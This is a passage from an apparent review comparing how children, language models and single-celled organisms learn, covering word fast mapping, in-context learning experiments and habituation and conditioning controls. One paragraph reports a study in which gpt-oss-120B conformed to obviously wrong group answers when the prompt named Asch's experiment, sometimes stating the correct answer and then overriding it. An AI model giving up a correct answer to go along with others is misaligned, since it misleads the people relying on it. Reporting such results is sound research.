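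Seven to ten days later, a research assistant showed the 19 three-year-olds nine colors and asked for the chromium one. Carey and Bartlett counted 47% of the answers as correct, and nearly all of these were choices of olive. But 35% of a control group who had never heard the word also got it right, presumably by guessing, and the difference was not statistically significant. Holland, Simpson and Riggs (2015) point out in *Young children retain fast mapped object labels* that this makes it hard to tell whether the children remembered anything.

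Other tests showed some signs of learning. Eight children understood a question about which words name colors, and four of them accepted "chromium" but rejected the invented word "tearval". One child called olive "crum". After two more exposures about ten weeks later, some children said they had forgotten what olive was called, so they had apparently learned that it had its own name. Others treated "chromium" as another word for green. Only one child learned the word fully, and eight never showed any sign of learning. Carey and Bartlett concluded that fast mapping gives children a small part of what there is to know about a word, and that they learn the rest during a long second phase called extended mapping.

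They also describe a dissertation by Rice in which 11 children who didn't know any color words needed an average of 85 trials to learn to say "red". Children who knew one or two color words did as well with "chromium" as those who knew nine or more. A child's ability to pick up a color word from one exposure therefore seems to depend on earlier, slower learning, as a model's in-context learning depends on pretraining.

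### What children remember

In 1997, Markson and Bloom reported much better memory. As Holland and colleagues describe the experiment, three- and four-year-olds and adults handled four familiar objects and six unfamiliar ones. The experimenter called one of the unfamiliar objects "the koba", a nonce word (one invented so that nobody could already know it). Other participants heard that an uncle had given the object to the experimenter, or saw a sticker put on it. A month later, both children and adults could still pick out the koba and the uncle's gift, so their good memory wasn't special to words. The children had forgotten where the sticker went.

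Horst and Samuelson (2008), in *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants*, found almost the opposite with younger children. They showed two-year-olds two familiar objects and an unfamiliar one and asked for, say, "the roke". Kucker and Samuelson (2010), in *Object and Word Familiarization Differentially Boost Retention in Fast-Mapping*, report that the children chose the unfamiliar object 69% of the time. Five minutes later, the children did no better than chance at finding a named object among three that had all been new to them. In a version with only one new name, 12 of 20 children chose the right object at first, but only three of those 12 found it again.

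Toddlers shown a block and an unfamiliar object can choose the right one when asked for "the roke", even though no one has told them what the word means. A common explanation is mutual exclusivity, the assumption that each object has only one name. The block already has a name, so the roke must be the other object. *The development of a word learning strategy* (Halberda, 2003) describes rival explanations. Children may reason that a speaker who wanted the block would have said "block", or they may simply match new names with new objects. On any of these accounts, a child can work out the answer on the spot without storing it, so a correct choice is poor evidence of a lasting memory.

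A small change in the procedure made a large difference to how many children remembered a new word. When Kucker and Samuelson let two-year-olds handle the unfamiliar objects beforehand, 10 of the 13 who chose correctly still knew the name after five minutes, compared with 8 of 18 without this preparation. Hearing the new words beforehand didn't help.

Vlach and Sandhofer (2012), in *Fast mapping across time*, also found rapid forgetting in three-year-olds and university students. They adapted Markson and Bloom's game but mentioned the koba only once, in passing. Most participants could find it immediately, but far fewer could after a week or a month. With another 162 children, they added aids that are common in such experiments. They told one group that the object was special. For a second group, they also said its name six times, and for a third, they did both and asked the children to say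 the word. Only the children who got all three aids showed no significant forgetting. The way researchers presented the word may therefore explain much of the excellent memory reported in earlier studies.

The kind of word matters too. Holland and colleagues taught each of 354 three- and four-year-olds one meaning of "koba" and later tested whether they remembered it. They left out of their results 50 children who had picked the wrong object when they first heard the word. Children who guessed would be right 33% of the time.

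| What "koba" named | Correct after five minutes | Correct after a week |
|---|---|---|
| An object | 71% | 58% |
| A shape | 76% | 36% |
| A color | 60% | 37% |
| A texture | 49% | 36% |

Only the object names survived the week, which may help explain why so few children remembered "chromium".

Researchers in this field disagree about what "learning" means, much as the psychologists who define it do. Horst and Samuelson included the five-minute delay so that success would require long-term memory, and *Prior Exposure and Toddlers' Sleep-Related Memory for Novel Words* also treats retention as part of learning a word. Vlach and Sandhofer, however, write about children forgetting learned words, which makes sense only if a child can learn a word and then lose it. If learning requires retention, many two-year-olds who hand over the roke have not learned its name. In Vlach and Sandhofer's usage,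 a model that loses a word along with its context may still have learned it.

### Working out a word from its use

In 2020, Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words, and it wrote plausible sentences using the words. The definitions provided most of the information GPT-3 needed, whereas children usually have to infer a word's meaning from how people use it.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, trained models to learn a new word from a few sentences, using a method called Minnow. They took five sentences containing the same uncommon word and replaced the word with a placeholder. For "ski", the model might read that Susie learned to [placeholder] last winter and that people [placeholder] on snowy mountains, and then have to predict another sentence containing the placeholder. The placeholder was the same for every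 word, so the weights couldn't store any one word's meaning under it. Training could only give the model a general way to work out how a word is used from the example sentences.

Wang and colleagues trained small models from scratch on 5.8 million tokens of speech to children, roughly what a child hears in a year. They tested the models on words held out of training, without changing the weights. The models received four example sentences for each of four new words, then chose which word belonged in another sentence. They were right 72% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Llama 3 with eight billion weights, which had been trained on far more text, got 71%. So a model doesn't need enormous amounts of text to become good at this, provided it is trained directly on the skill.

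The small models' success is also better evidence of learning than Llama's. Llama had already been trained on text about skiing, so it only had to match a new name to it. The small models' training data did not include the test words, although it could have included related ones, since the researchers counted "ski" and "skiing" as different words. The test still covers only part of knowing a word, because it measures only whether a model can pick out the sentences that suit the word. A child who knows what skiing is can also point to someone doing it.

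Korean slang provides a test with real new words. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (October 2026) published 4,271 recent Korean coinages with the year each first appeared. One, *gapbunssa*, means a sudden awkward silence and takes one syllable from each of three words. Because the researchers knew roughly when each model's training data ended, they could separate what a model had stored in its weights from what it inferred from context.

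Given a word by itself, 13 commercial models correctly defined an average of 34.7% of words from before their training cutoff and 11.1% of later words. Adding one sentence that contained the word raised the figure for later words to 31.2%. That 20-point increase is in-context learning from a single exposure. When the models only had to choose which of four words filled a gap, they were right 83% of the time for later words. Like Carey and Bartlett's children, they often seem to have had some information about a word they couldn't define.

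### How far a new name extends

A learner who has seen one dax also has to decide what else counts as a dax. *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and vision-language models, which process images as well as text, make this decision. The researchers created pictures of 90 things and gave each thing a made-up name. Thirty were familiar, such as a chair called a "blomwich"; thirty combined familiar things, such as a boar and a toaster; and thirty resembled nothing that exists. The researchers then altered each picture step by step, for example by deforming the object's shape, changing its texture or adding parts.

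Thirty people and five models saw a picture with a new name, then an altered version, and rated from 1 to 7 whether the name could apply to both. Both groups were less likely to extend the name after a change in shape than after a change in texture. But the models extended names to altered objects that people rejected. The models included GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the best models of late 2026 may do better.

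In a separate test, the models had to supply the name themselves. They used the nonce names most for the unfamiliar things and least for the familiar ones. GPT-4o Mini in particular tended to write "chair" for a chair that the prompt had just called a blomwich. This only partly resembles mutual exclusivity, to which Tür and colleagues compare it. A toddler who knows what a block is can use that knowledge to work out which object is the roke. In this test the prompt had already supplied the name, so the word "chair" was no help to the model and only competed with that name. The models were also asked for the name that best described the picture, and "chair" was a fairly good answer to that.

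Kim and colleagues found a similar effect of familiarity. When they told commercial models what a coined word meant, the models got better at identifying how speakers had formed it, by 10.8 points for words from after the cutoff but only 3.3 points for earlier ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model's existing analysis of a word is hard to correct. Definitions may also have helped less with the earlier words because the models already knew many of them.

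Learners also have to work out which grammatical patterns a new word fits. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (Bonial, Post and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of doing this. In coercion, a reader adjusts a word's meaning to suit its surroundings, as when they take "the bottle" in "I drank the bottle" to mean its contents. In preemption, a speaker avoids a combination because other people never use it where one would expect it. English speakers say "the cat is asleep" and "the sleeping cat", but not "the asleep cat". They also avoid putting invented adjectives of the same type as "asleep" before a noun.

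Larger models could interpret nonce words by coercion, but even the largest tested didn't show preemption with them. Bonial and colleagues explain that text contains the combinations people used, not the ones they avoided. That can't be the whole explanation, because people don't hear the avoided combinations either. The result is also better evidence about what the models learned in pretraining than about in-context learning. Although the nonce word was in the prompt, a model would have had to learn the restriction on such adjectives from its training text.

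### How vocabularies grow

Comparing a child's vocabulary with a model's usually means comparing years of experience with pretraining, which is in-weight learning. In August 2026, Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, made this comparison using parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months could say. In Frank's model, a child accumulates evidence about a word until they start to use it. If exposure is steady, the odds that a child of age *t* says a given word grow as

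$$\text{odds}\;\propto\;t^{\kappa}$$

With *κ* = 1, every hour of listening counts equally. When a child's age increases by 10%, from 20 to 22 months, the odds that the child says the word also rise by 10%. Frank's estimates of *κ* ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across five groups of children. Even with the lowest estimate, the odds multiply by about 2.7 over the same two months. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after hearing it a few times at the zoo.

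Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. The models' values of *κ* stayed close to 1, so later text did not become more useful in the way later experience did for children. Possible reasons include that children's memory matures and that they use familiar words to work out new ones. The evidence is statistical, and parents' reports partly measure how readily a child talks.

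Despite this result, models can learn to pick up words quickly from a prompt. Minnow's small models, trained on speech from the same collection, became good at this because their training rewarded using earlier sentences to work out a word. But doing well in context doesn't keep a model's stored vocabulary up to date. Kim and colleagues followed five models over time, and each could define only 13% to 30% of the words from its own cutoff year without help.

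### Which differences matter for the word "learning"

Most of these differences concern how well models learn. A toddler who calls every four-legged animal "dog" has learned a word, though not its exact meaning, and the same can be true of a model that applies "dax" too broadly. A model can also be learning even if it needs more text than a child or fails to recognize a pattern that speakers avoid. If it keeps using a known name instead of a new one, that is also weak evidence against learning. If you tell someone that a chair is a blomwich, they will probably go on saying "chair", but they may still remember the new name.

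A model's inferences from one exposure matter more. If a model can define *gapbunssa* only after reading a sentence that contains the word, the sentence supplied information the model lacked. That information is often only a new name for a familiar idea, but much of children's word learning is like that too. Even Fodor, who denied that people learn new concepts, accepted that they learn what words stand for.

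Retention matters too, but forgetting alone doesn't set models apart, since two-year-olds can forget a name within five minutes. The larger difference is whether earlier exposure helps when the word comes up again. When Carey and Bartlett's children heard "chromium" again after ten weeks, almost all of those who had learned anything made progress. Carey and Bartlett took this as a sign that the children were building on what they remembered from the first exposure, though the extra exposures could explain some of the progress. A model with frozen weights starts from the same point each time the word appears in a new context, unless something outside the network has stored the earlier text. By itself, the model can do something like fast mapping but not extended mapping, the process by which a word like "chromium" becomes part of a child's vocabulary.

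## Human learning experiments given to language models

Most laboratory studies of learning use dozens or hundreds of trials so that researchers can follow how responses change with experience. Many of these studies need only simple stimuli, a choice and some feedback, which researchers can write out as text and give to a language model.

### From a laboratory task to a prompt

In a task that Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave to people and models, an invented word appears and the learner answers "left" or "right". A correct answer earns $25 or $5 and a wrong one earns nothing. There are four words, and the correct answer for each depends on a hidden context. Now and then the context switches without warning, which reverses the correct answers for all four words. Each line of the model's prompt records one trial,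 as in this made-up session:

```
baf left $25
teq right $5
dru left $5
zir right $25
teq right $5
baf right $25
zir
```

In the sixth line, the answer for "baf" has changed. A learner who treats each word separately will keep answering "right" for "zir". One who infers that the context has switched will answer "left", even though "zir" hasn't come up since the switch.

Zeng and Wang count the model's answer as "left" or "right" according to which word it assigns the higher probability. They then add the correct answer and its reward to the prompt, regardless of the model's answer, and present the next word. Human participants, by contrast, saw the result of their own choice. With two options, both kinds of feedback give the same information, but the model's prompt never contains a loss.

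Researchers draw a learning curve by running many sessions and plotting the share of correct answers at each trial. A model's weights stay fixed throughout, so any rise in its curve must come from the growing prompt.

### Fast inference and slow association

Zeng and Wang aligned their accuracy curves at the moment of the switch. In some sessions, accuracy fell almost to zero on the first trial of the new context, because the learner was still following the old rule, then rose on the next trial to more than 90% for people and about 80% for models. In other sessions, accuracy recovered slowly, as if the learner were relearning the words one by one. Both patterns occurred in people and in models.

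The similarity between the fast curves is less impressive than it looks, because the sharp recovery follows largely from how Zeng and Wang sorted the sessions. They counted a session as fast if accuracy on the trial after the first error was significantly above chance. With 15 switches in a session, that takes at least 12 correct answers, or 80%.

The share of sessions passed is more informative. Open-weight base models (those without further training to follow instructions) passed 16.2% of sessions, and larger models passed more often. A learner that relearned each word separately would almost never pass by luck, so some of these models seem to infer the switch.

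People passed more often than models, but the comparison favors people. Zeng and Wang excluded 17 of 58 human sessions for accuracy below 80%. A context lasted about 23 trials on average, so someone who made one error per word after every switch could score at most about 83%. The cutoff would remove most people who learned this slowly and made any other mistakes. The standard for models was looser, requiring only above-chance accuracy just before the switches.

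Zeng and Wang also trained a simple classifier to read the hidden context from the open models' activations for two of the words, then tested it on the other two. It scored 85% in fast sessions and 75% in slow ones. The models apparently represented the context partly separately from the words, as hippocampal recordings suggest people do. Fine-tuning on similar sessions raised the share of fast sessions to 76.1%. This is in-weight learning, but it improved the models' use of their context.

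### Learning from rewards

In an early study, *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) described four casinos to Claude v1.3, a model now long out of date. Each casino had two slot machines that paid 50 cents or nothing. The prompt listed every earlier play with its payout and asked which machine to play next. Over 96 plays, the model increasingly chose the better machines, at a rate similar to people's.

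Schubert and colleagues described its choices with the Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard account of conditioning since 1972. A learner keeps an estimate *V* of what an option is worth and, after each reward *r*, corrects a fraction *α* of the error:

$$V\;\leftarrow\;V+\alpha\,(r-V)$$

Fitted separately for good and bad surprises, the learning rate *α* was 0.87 for outcomes better than expected and 0.10 for worse ones. At these rates, a win raises an estimate of 25 cents to about 47 cents, but a loss lowers it only to 22.5. People also learn more from good surprises than from bad ones, but the difference is smaller.

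When the prompt also reported what the other machine would have paid, the bias reversed for that machine, so that bad news had more effect than good news. The bias disappeared for plays that the model had not chosen itself. Earlier experiments had found both patterns in people. But the fitted rates summarize choices and don't show that Claude calculated anything like *V*. A learner that tended to repeat its choices could look much the same, because it would seem to ignore its losses.

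Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, searched for an error signal inside Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. In their main task, a first choice led to one of two places and only a second choice brought a reward, so the first choice was worth only what it led to. Temporal-difference learning handles this with the error

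$$\delta=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the estimated value of action *a* in situation *s*, *s′* is the situation that follows, and *γ* discounts later rewards. Suppose "left" has a value of 0.5 and leads to a place where the best action is worth 0.8. With *γ* at 0.9, the error is 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22, so the value of "left" rises before any reward has arrived. Neuroscientists have linked errors of this kind to dopamine in several species.

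Demircan and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents Llama's activations as combinations of a few features at a time. One feature correlated at 0.58 with the temporal-difference error. That leaves two thirds of the variation unexplained, but switching the feature off made Llama significantly worse at the task. The error signal that Zhou and colleagues found in their priming vectors had no such role until they edited it.

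In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of a program that was learning to navigate a grid. It predicted the same moves better when the prompt included the real rewards than when it included random ones, so Llama was using the rewards and not only continuing a pattern of moves. Comparing real with random rewards is the kind of control De Houwer and colleagues ask for.

### Curves that rise and curves that stay flat

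Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen-3 models up to 49 inputs and their outputs from a randomly generated function and asked for the output at a new input. They compared the models with two statistical methods, not with people. One method returns the output of the nearest input in the prompt. The other, Gaussian process regression, is given the family the function came from, so its predictions are close to the best possible.

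The models' errors fell with more demonstrations, stayed well below those of the nearest-neighbor method, and often approached those of the regression. So the models were doing more than looking up the closest example. The models with 14 and 32 billion weights did no differently from each other, but both did better than the one with 8 billion.

Results with artificial languages were less encouraging. Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, repeated three classic experiments with GPT-4o and o3-mini. In one, every sentence has two phrases, each made of a marker and a content word. "Alt" might go with "deech" and "tasp", and "erd" with "hift" and "ghope", so "alt deech erd hift" is grammatical and "alt hift erd deech" isn't. After 24 example sentences, learners judged 96 new sentences in four blocks, without feedback. People's errors fell from block to block, especially when the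 markers were very frequent, while the models' errors stayed about the same.

All 24 examples were in the context before the first block began, so the models may have learned from them even though their performance stayed flat across blocks. GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the grammatical sentences and none of the ungrammatical ones, and made slightly fewer errors overall than people did. Unlike people, it didn't improve further during the test. O3-mini rejected nearly every sentence, and in many runs its output described checking for exact matches with the examples.

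An experiment on plurals reversed the order. In one version, five of nine invented nouns took the ending "-ka" and the rest were irregular. In the other, only three took "-ka". Adults put "-ka" on new nouns 65% of the time in the first version and 52% in the second, compared with 76% and 57% for o3-mini and 42% and 5% for GPT-4o. Whether a model learns like a person evidently depends on the task and the model, but five to fifteen runs per condition are too few for fine distinctions.

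### Blocking, extinction and spacing

Conditioning research offers sharper tests because rival theories predict different results. If a rat already knows that a light predicts a shock, and a tone then accompanies the light before the shock, the rat learns little about the tone. Psychologists call this blocking, which is unrelated to the blocked practice in Russin and colleagues' experiments. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, animals learn from prediction errors, and there is no error here because the light already predicts the shock. A learner that only counted pairings would still link the tone to the shock.

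In *Attention as Conditioning*, Qiao (2025) tested small attention networks trained from scratch to form associations in context. On a scale where zero means no blocking, networks with ordinary softmax attention scored 0.006. A variant called DeltaNet, which stores only the error in its current prediction, scored 0.259.

Ordinary attention did show extinction. After eight trials of the cue without its outcome, the response to the cue had fallen by 94%. The response partly returned when Qiao restored the context of the original pairings, as it does in animals. Attention keeps the original trials and can still match a query to them, so the result is easy to explain without error correction.

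These networks had only one or two layers, so a deep language model could still show blocking. A single step of gradient descent from zero produces no blocking, because it adds up each example's contribution independently. Several steps would produce it, because each later step corrects for what the earlier ones explained. Looking for blocking in a full-sized language model would therefore be a useful test of the gradient-descent view.

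Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) came closer to everyday use in *ImplicitMemBench*. In their conditioning items, a dialogue paired a cue, such as a keyword, with a failure four times and then moved on to something unrelated. When the cue returned, they scored whether the model's first action avoided the failure. The benchmark also covers priming and newly taught procedures, and none of the 17 models scored above 66% overall. Scores were 75.0% where the model had to develop a preference but only 17.6% where it had to hold back a response. Missing information can't be the reason, because the failures were still in the prompt, which was only about 500 tokens long. The models may have learned the connection between cue and failure without acting on it, like Tolman and Honzik's rats, or they may never have learned it.

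Spacing out repetition helps people remember, but the evidence on whether it helps language models is conflicting. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a model recalled a list of facts better when ten copies of "Humpty Dumpty" came between two readings of the list than when they came after the second. But putting the rhymes in between also moved the second reading closer to the test, which could explain the benefit. In *The Price of Meaning* (2026), an attention-based system recalled everything when repetitions were massed together and nothing when they were spaced out. The paper attributes this to the filler text, which pushed the material beyond the length of text the system could use.

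### How training shapes the use of context

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, trained 530 people and many small transformers on the same kind of puzzle. Seven pictures and seven numbers alternate around a ring, with a copy of one of the pictures in the center. The correct answer is always the number three steps clockwise from that picture's place on the ring. Learners are not told this rule, but they get feedback. They can discover the rule or memorize which number goes with each picture.

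The researchers varied how often each picture appeared, making the frequency of the *k*th most common picture proportional to *k*^−α. At *α* = 0 all the pictures are equally common, and at *α* = 4 the most common one appears 16 times as often as the next. They then tested learners without feedback, on a task where guessing gives 10% accuracy. New pictures required learners to use the rule, while old pictures whose answer was no longer in the ring required memory.

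| Learner and training | New pictures (rule) | Old pictures (memory) |
|---|---|---|
| People, equal frequencies | 86% | 7% |
| People, very unequal frequencies | 17% | 97% |
| Transformers, equal frequencies | Nearly 100% | About chance |
| Transformers, very unequal frequencies | About chance | Nearly 100% |

People and transformers both switched strategies at around *α* = 1, and a balanced mix of varied and repeated examples let them learn both strategies. Only people benefited from seeing more varied examples early in training.

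Most of this comparison concerns learning in weights. Feedback during training changed the networks' weights, which came to store both the memorized answers and the three-step rule. Only the test on new pictures measured in-context learning, and there the context supplied one number, which the network found with a rule it already had. The study shows that similar experience leads people and transformers to rely on context, but it provides much less evidence about whether they use the context in the same way.

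### Does a matching curve mean a shared process?

Some human-looking learning curves are easy to produce. In *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025), Kolling, Vo and Toneva repeated a pair of tokens in the prompts of six base models. Accuracy at predicting the second token rose to between 90% and 100% and leveled off, like a person's practice curve. Simple copying by induction heads could account for much of that. With more repetition, two models then got worse, one after only 40 repetitions, and Kolling and colleagues don't know why.

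Models have also been trained on descriptions of many famous experiments, and may produce the expected result because it was in their training data. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) demonstrated this with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people judge the length of a line after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt described a routine task, but conformed 83.3% of the time when the prompt named Asch's experiment, sometimes stating the correct answer and then overriding it. Two Llama models hardly conformed in either case. Asch's experiment doesn't test learning, but these results are a good reason to keep an experiment's name out of the prompt, as the casino and "baf" tasks did.

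Recognizing the experiments doesn't seem to explain most of the models' results, though. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 258 experiments on 50 models. The models could rarely name the paper an experiment came from (0.11% of the time for open-weight models and 3.26% for proprietary ones), and recognizing an experiment didn't appear to make their responses more like people's. In *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), two models usually recognized a well-known trust game but failed to reproduce how people play it. Another model, gpt-oss-120B, reproduced a different result without recognizing the study.

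Training on the literature gives a model only limited help with a learning task. Zeng and Wang drew new words for every session, and Akata and colleagues generated new functions. A model trained on every paper on reversal learning would still need the prompt to determine whether "baf" goes with "left". Imitation could explain humanlike mistakes, such as giving too little weight to losses, but not how the model gets the answers right.

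Networks can make even these humanlike mistakes without imitating people. Schubert and colleagues trained small networks only on slot-machine tasks, with no text about people, and the networks showed the same optimism bias, which also reversed for unchosen machines and disappeared when the networks had no choice. The bias may be a good strategy in such tasks that people and networks reach separately. They would then have learned similar behavior, but the process behind it could still differ.

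Researchers can also train a model to match people. Centaur is a language model fine-tuned on the choices of participants in psychology experiments, and it performs well across 160 of them. Liu and Ding (*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, 2025) question whether it understands the tasks or exploits statistical cues. Either way, a match with human learning curves would be weak evidence about in-context learning, because the fit comes partly from changes to its weights. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, 2025) report that different models respond very differently to new items, so a match on familiar ones may not carry over.

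Another difference is that people have to remember earlier trials, while the model's prompt contains all of them. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) describes a control for this in a 188-trial alchemy game where learners choose their own goals. People tested hypotheses more systematically than models did. Cutting the models' context to as few as 12 trials lowered most models' accuracy but hardly changed which goals they chose. Access to all earlier trials therefore helps explain how well the models did, but not why their strategy differed from people's.

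The researchers rightly call this a crude imitation of human memory, since people's memories of old trials fade and blend instead of vanishing at a fixed point. A reverse control would give people a written log of every trial. In the "baf" task, they would have less to remember, but they would still have to work out from one unexpected answer that all four had changed.

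## Minimal tests of learning from cells and simple organisms

Biologists can't give organisms without neurons instructions or ask them what they remember, so to claim that a single cell learns, they have had to specify the minimum that an observer must see. They usually start with habituation, a decline in the response to a repeated stimulus. For example, someone who moves to a flat beside a railway soon stops noticing the trains.

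Habituation is useful because defensive responses have drawbacks. *Habituation as optimal filtering* gives the example of *Mimosa*, a plant that folds its leaflets when touched and can't photosynthesize well while they are folded. In steady rain, the leaflets open again even though drops keep hitting them.

### Ruling out tiredness

A response can also stop because a muscle is tired or because strong stimulation has dulled a sense organ. Thompson and Spencer drew up the first list of habituation's characteristics in 1966, and Rankin and colleagues revised it in 2009. *Habituation to pain* reports that the revised definition excludes both muscle fatigue and this dulling, which is called sensory adaptation.

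*Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann, 2026) lists ten characteristics of habituation but treats only two as necessary. The response has to decrease as the stimulus is repeated and return after the stimulus stops, which is called spontaneous recovery. A tired muscle meets both criteria, so experimenters need other tests to rule out fatigue.

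Two tests help distinguish habituation from fatigue. The first is stimulus specificity. A resident who no longer notices passing trains still hears a knock at the door. The second is dishabituation, in which a strong, unrelated stimulus restores the response to the old one. After a loud bang in the kitchen, the resident notices the next train. Fatigue would explain neither result, because a tired muscle couldn't respond to the knock and the bang wouldn't rest it. To exclude sensory adaptation, Abramson and Chicas-Mosier (2016), in *Learning in Plants*, recommend leaving long gaps between stimuli, or testing some time after training, so that any adaptation wears off.

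### How little habituation requires

Smart and colleagues show that a single changing quantity is enough for the two necessary characteristics. Let *u* be the stimulus, *y* the response and *x* a memory of recent stimulation that leaks away:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\beta u-\alpha x,\qquad y=\frac{u}{1+x^{N}}$$

Suppose that *N* is 1, that each tap has strength 1 and adds 1 to *x*, and that *x* halves before the next tap. The responses to the first four taps are then 1, 0.67, 0.57 and 0.53. If the taps stop for five intervals, the next response recovers to 0.94.

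An electronic circuit with a capacitor and a diode behaves in much the same way. *Optogenetically induced cellular habituation in non-neuronal cells* (Bonzanni, Rouleau and colleagues, 2020) reports similar behavior in human kidney cells engineered to react to light.

In this model, *α*, *β* and *N* never change. They correspond to a network's weights, while *x* is more like its activations. Anyone who accepts this kind of habituation as learning therefore can't reject in-context learning just because the weights stay the same. Others will conclude that this standard for learning is too low, because a capacitor would meet it.

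The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka describe learning in terms of memory. An experience changes something inside the organism (encoding), a trace remains after the experience ends (storage), and the trace changes how the organism responds later (retrieval). *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on slime molds, cites them in describing organisms as able to learn if they can store and retrieve information about past events and so change their behavior. The circuit arguably meets this description too, with the capacitor's charge as the trace.

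### Habituation without neurons

The single-celled organism *Stentor coeruleus* contracts into a ball when jolted. UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) describes a device that jolted dishes of these cells once a minute until most of them stopped contracting. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation for this habituation, because cells that have stopped responding to the usual jolt still contract when the jolt is stronger.

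*Stentor* that have habituated once also habituate faster the second time, as animals do. One reviewer of *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* had seen this effect before but suspected that the cells hadn't fully recovered from the first series of stimuli. To address this, the paper compares the two series at points where the cells were equally likely to contract. The response was falling at different rates even at those points, so the cells must have kept some trace of the first series besides a lower chance of contracting.

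Sensory adaptation is harder to exclude. Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, conclude that the cell forms the memory by chemically modifying its touch receptors. In an animal, a change confined to the sense organ might not count as habituation, but a single cell has no brain where the change could happen instead. The altered response in the second series is better evidence of learning than the decline in the first, because a receptor that had only been dulled and then recovered should respond as it did before.

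The slime mold *Physarum* is a single giant cell that crawls in search of food. *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* describes experiments by Boisseau and colleagues in which the mold crossed a bridge to a new patch of food once a day. Some bridges contained quinine, which it normally avoids. *Thoughts from the forest floor* reports that the molds' aversion to quinine declined over five days, but molds habituated to quinine still avoided caffeine, and those habituated to caffeine still avoided quinine. Fatigue or general sensory adaptation is therefore unlikely to explain the decline.

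Holmes and Gruenberg got a similar result with *Mimosa* in 1965, according to Abramson and Chicas-Mosier. They let water drops fall on the leaflets until the leaflets no longer closed, then touched them with a finger, and the leaflets closed. Applewhite tried to demonstrate dishabituation in 1972 but failed. Gagliano and colleagues later dropped whole plants repeatedly and reported habituation with both short- and long-term recall. Abramson and Chicas-Mosier call this the most comprehensive *Mimosa* study, but say that an independent laboratory needs to repeat it because so many earlier plant results had failed to replicate.

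### Controls for associative learning

Habituation involves only one stimulus, whereas the foo/bar prompt pairs sentences with labels, so classical conditioning is a closer comparison. An animal that flinches at a tone after several pairings of tone and shock may have learned that the two go together, or the shocks may have made it flinch at everything. To distinguish these explanations, experimenters give a control group the same number of tones and shocks, but at separate times. In a stricter version, the truly random control, the shocks are timed independently of the tones.

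The reason for the random control is that conditioning depends on how much the signal changes the probability of what follows. For a wire that sometimes carries food, this is

$$\Delta P=P(\text{food}\mid\text{wire})-P(\text{food}\mid\text{no wire})$$

If food is as likely without the wire as with it, *ΔP* is zero, and the animal shouldn't learn to approach the wire, no matter how often food and the wire occur together.

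Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) reopened a dispute that centers on this difference in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*. In 1952, Beatrice Gelber dipped a wire into a culture of *Paramecium*, a swimming single-celled organism that eats bacteria. On every third training trial, she coated the wire with bacteria. In the final test the wire was clean, but more cells clung to it than before training. Cells trained with a clean wire throughout showed no such change.

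Donald Jensen objected that bacteria left in the water were attracting the cells. Gelber replied that she had stirred the culture between trials and that Jensen had used far more bacteria than she had. Gershman and colleagues add that so many leftover bacteria could have prevented learning by bringing *ΔP* close to zero.

Katz and Deterline then replicated Gelber's result but found that the response vanished if they stirred the culture vigorously before the test. They thought the stirring had dispersed the leftover bacteria. Gershman and colleagues suggest instead that it broke the relation between wire and food, but a single stir after training seems unlikely to have done that. They also quote a better reply from James McConnell, who pointed out that even a well-trained rat might not run a maze if someone had just shaken it.

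Gershman and colleagues find Gelber's evidence convincing. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a “Swimming Neuron”* is more doubtful and says many studies in this field lack proper controls. In The Scientist's *Can Single Cells Learn*, Gershman said the criticism of Gelber stuck "because it fit with people's predisposition".

A later experiment avoids the problem of leftover food and gives stronger evidence of learning than Gelber's wire experiment. Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid (1979), in *Classical conditioning in paramecia*, paired a vibration with an electric shock that makes the cells jerk backward. The cells increasingly jerked at the vibration before the shock arrived. Cells that received the same vibrations and shocks unpaired showed no sustained increase, although any chemical change caused by the shocks should have affected them too.

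Other claims are less secure:

- In *Mimosa*, Holmes and Gruenberg paired a light touch with a shock for four days and found no conditioning. Two later studies reported success with light as the signal, but an attempt to replicate the first of them failed.
- *Cell Motility and Cancer* summarizes experiments on more than 700 amoebae, in which researchers paired an electric field with a chemical attractant and reported that cells learned the association and later forgot it.
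- According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, *Stentor* contracted more readily to a weak tap after about ten pairings with a strong one, but this effect then faded. The weak tap already caused some contractions, so the strong taps may just have made the cells more excitable. A group given the same taps unpaired would help to settle this.

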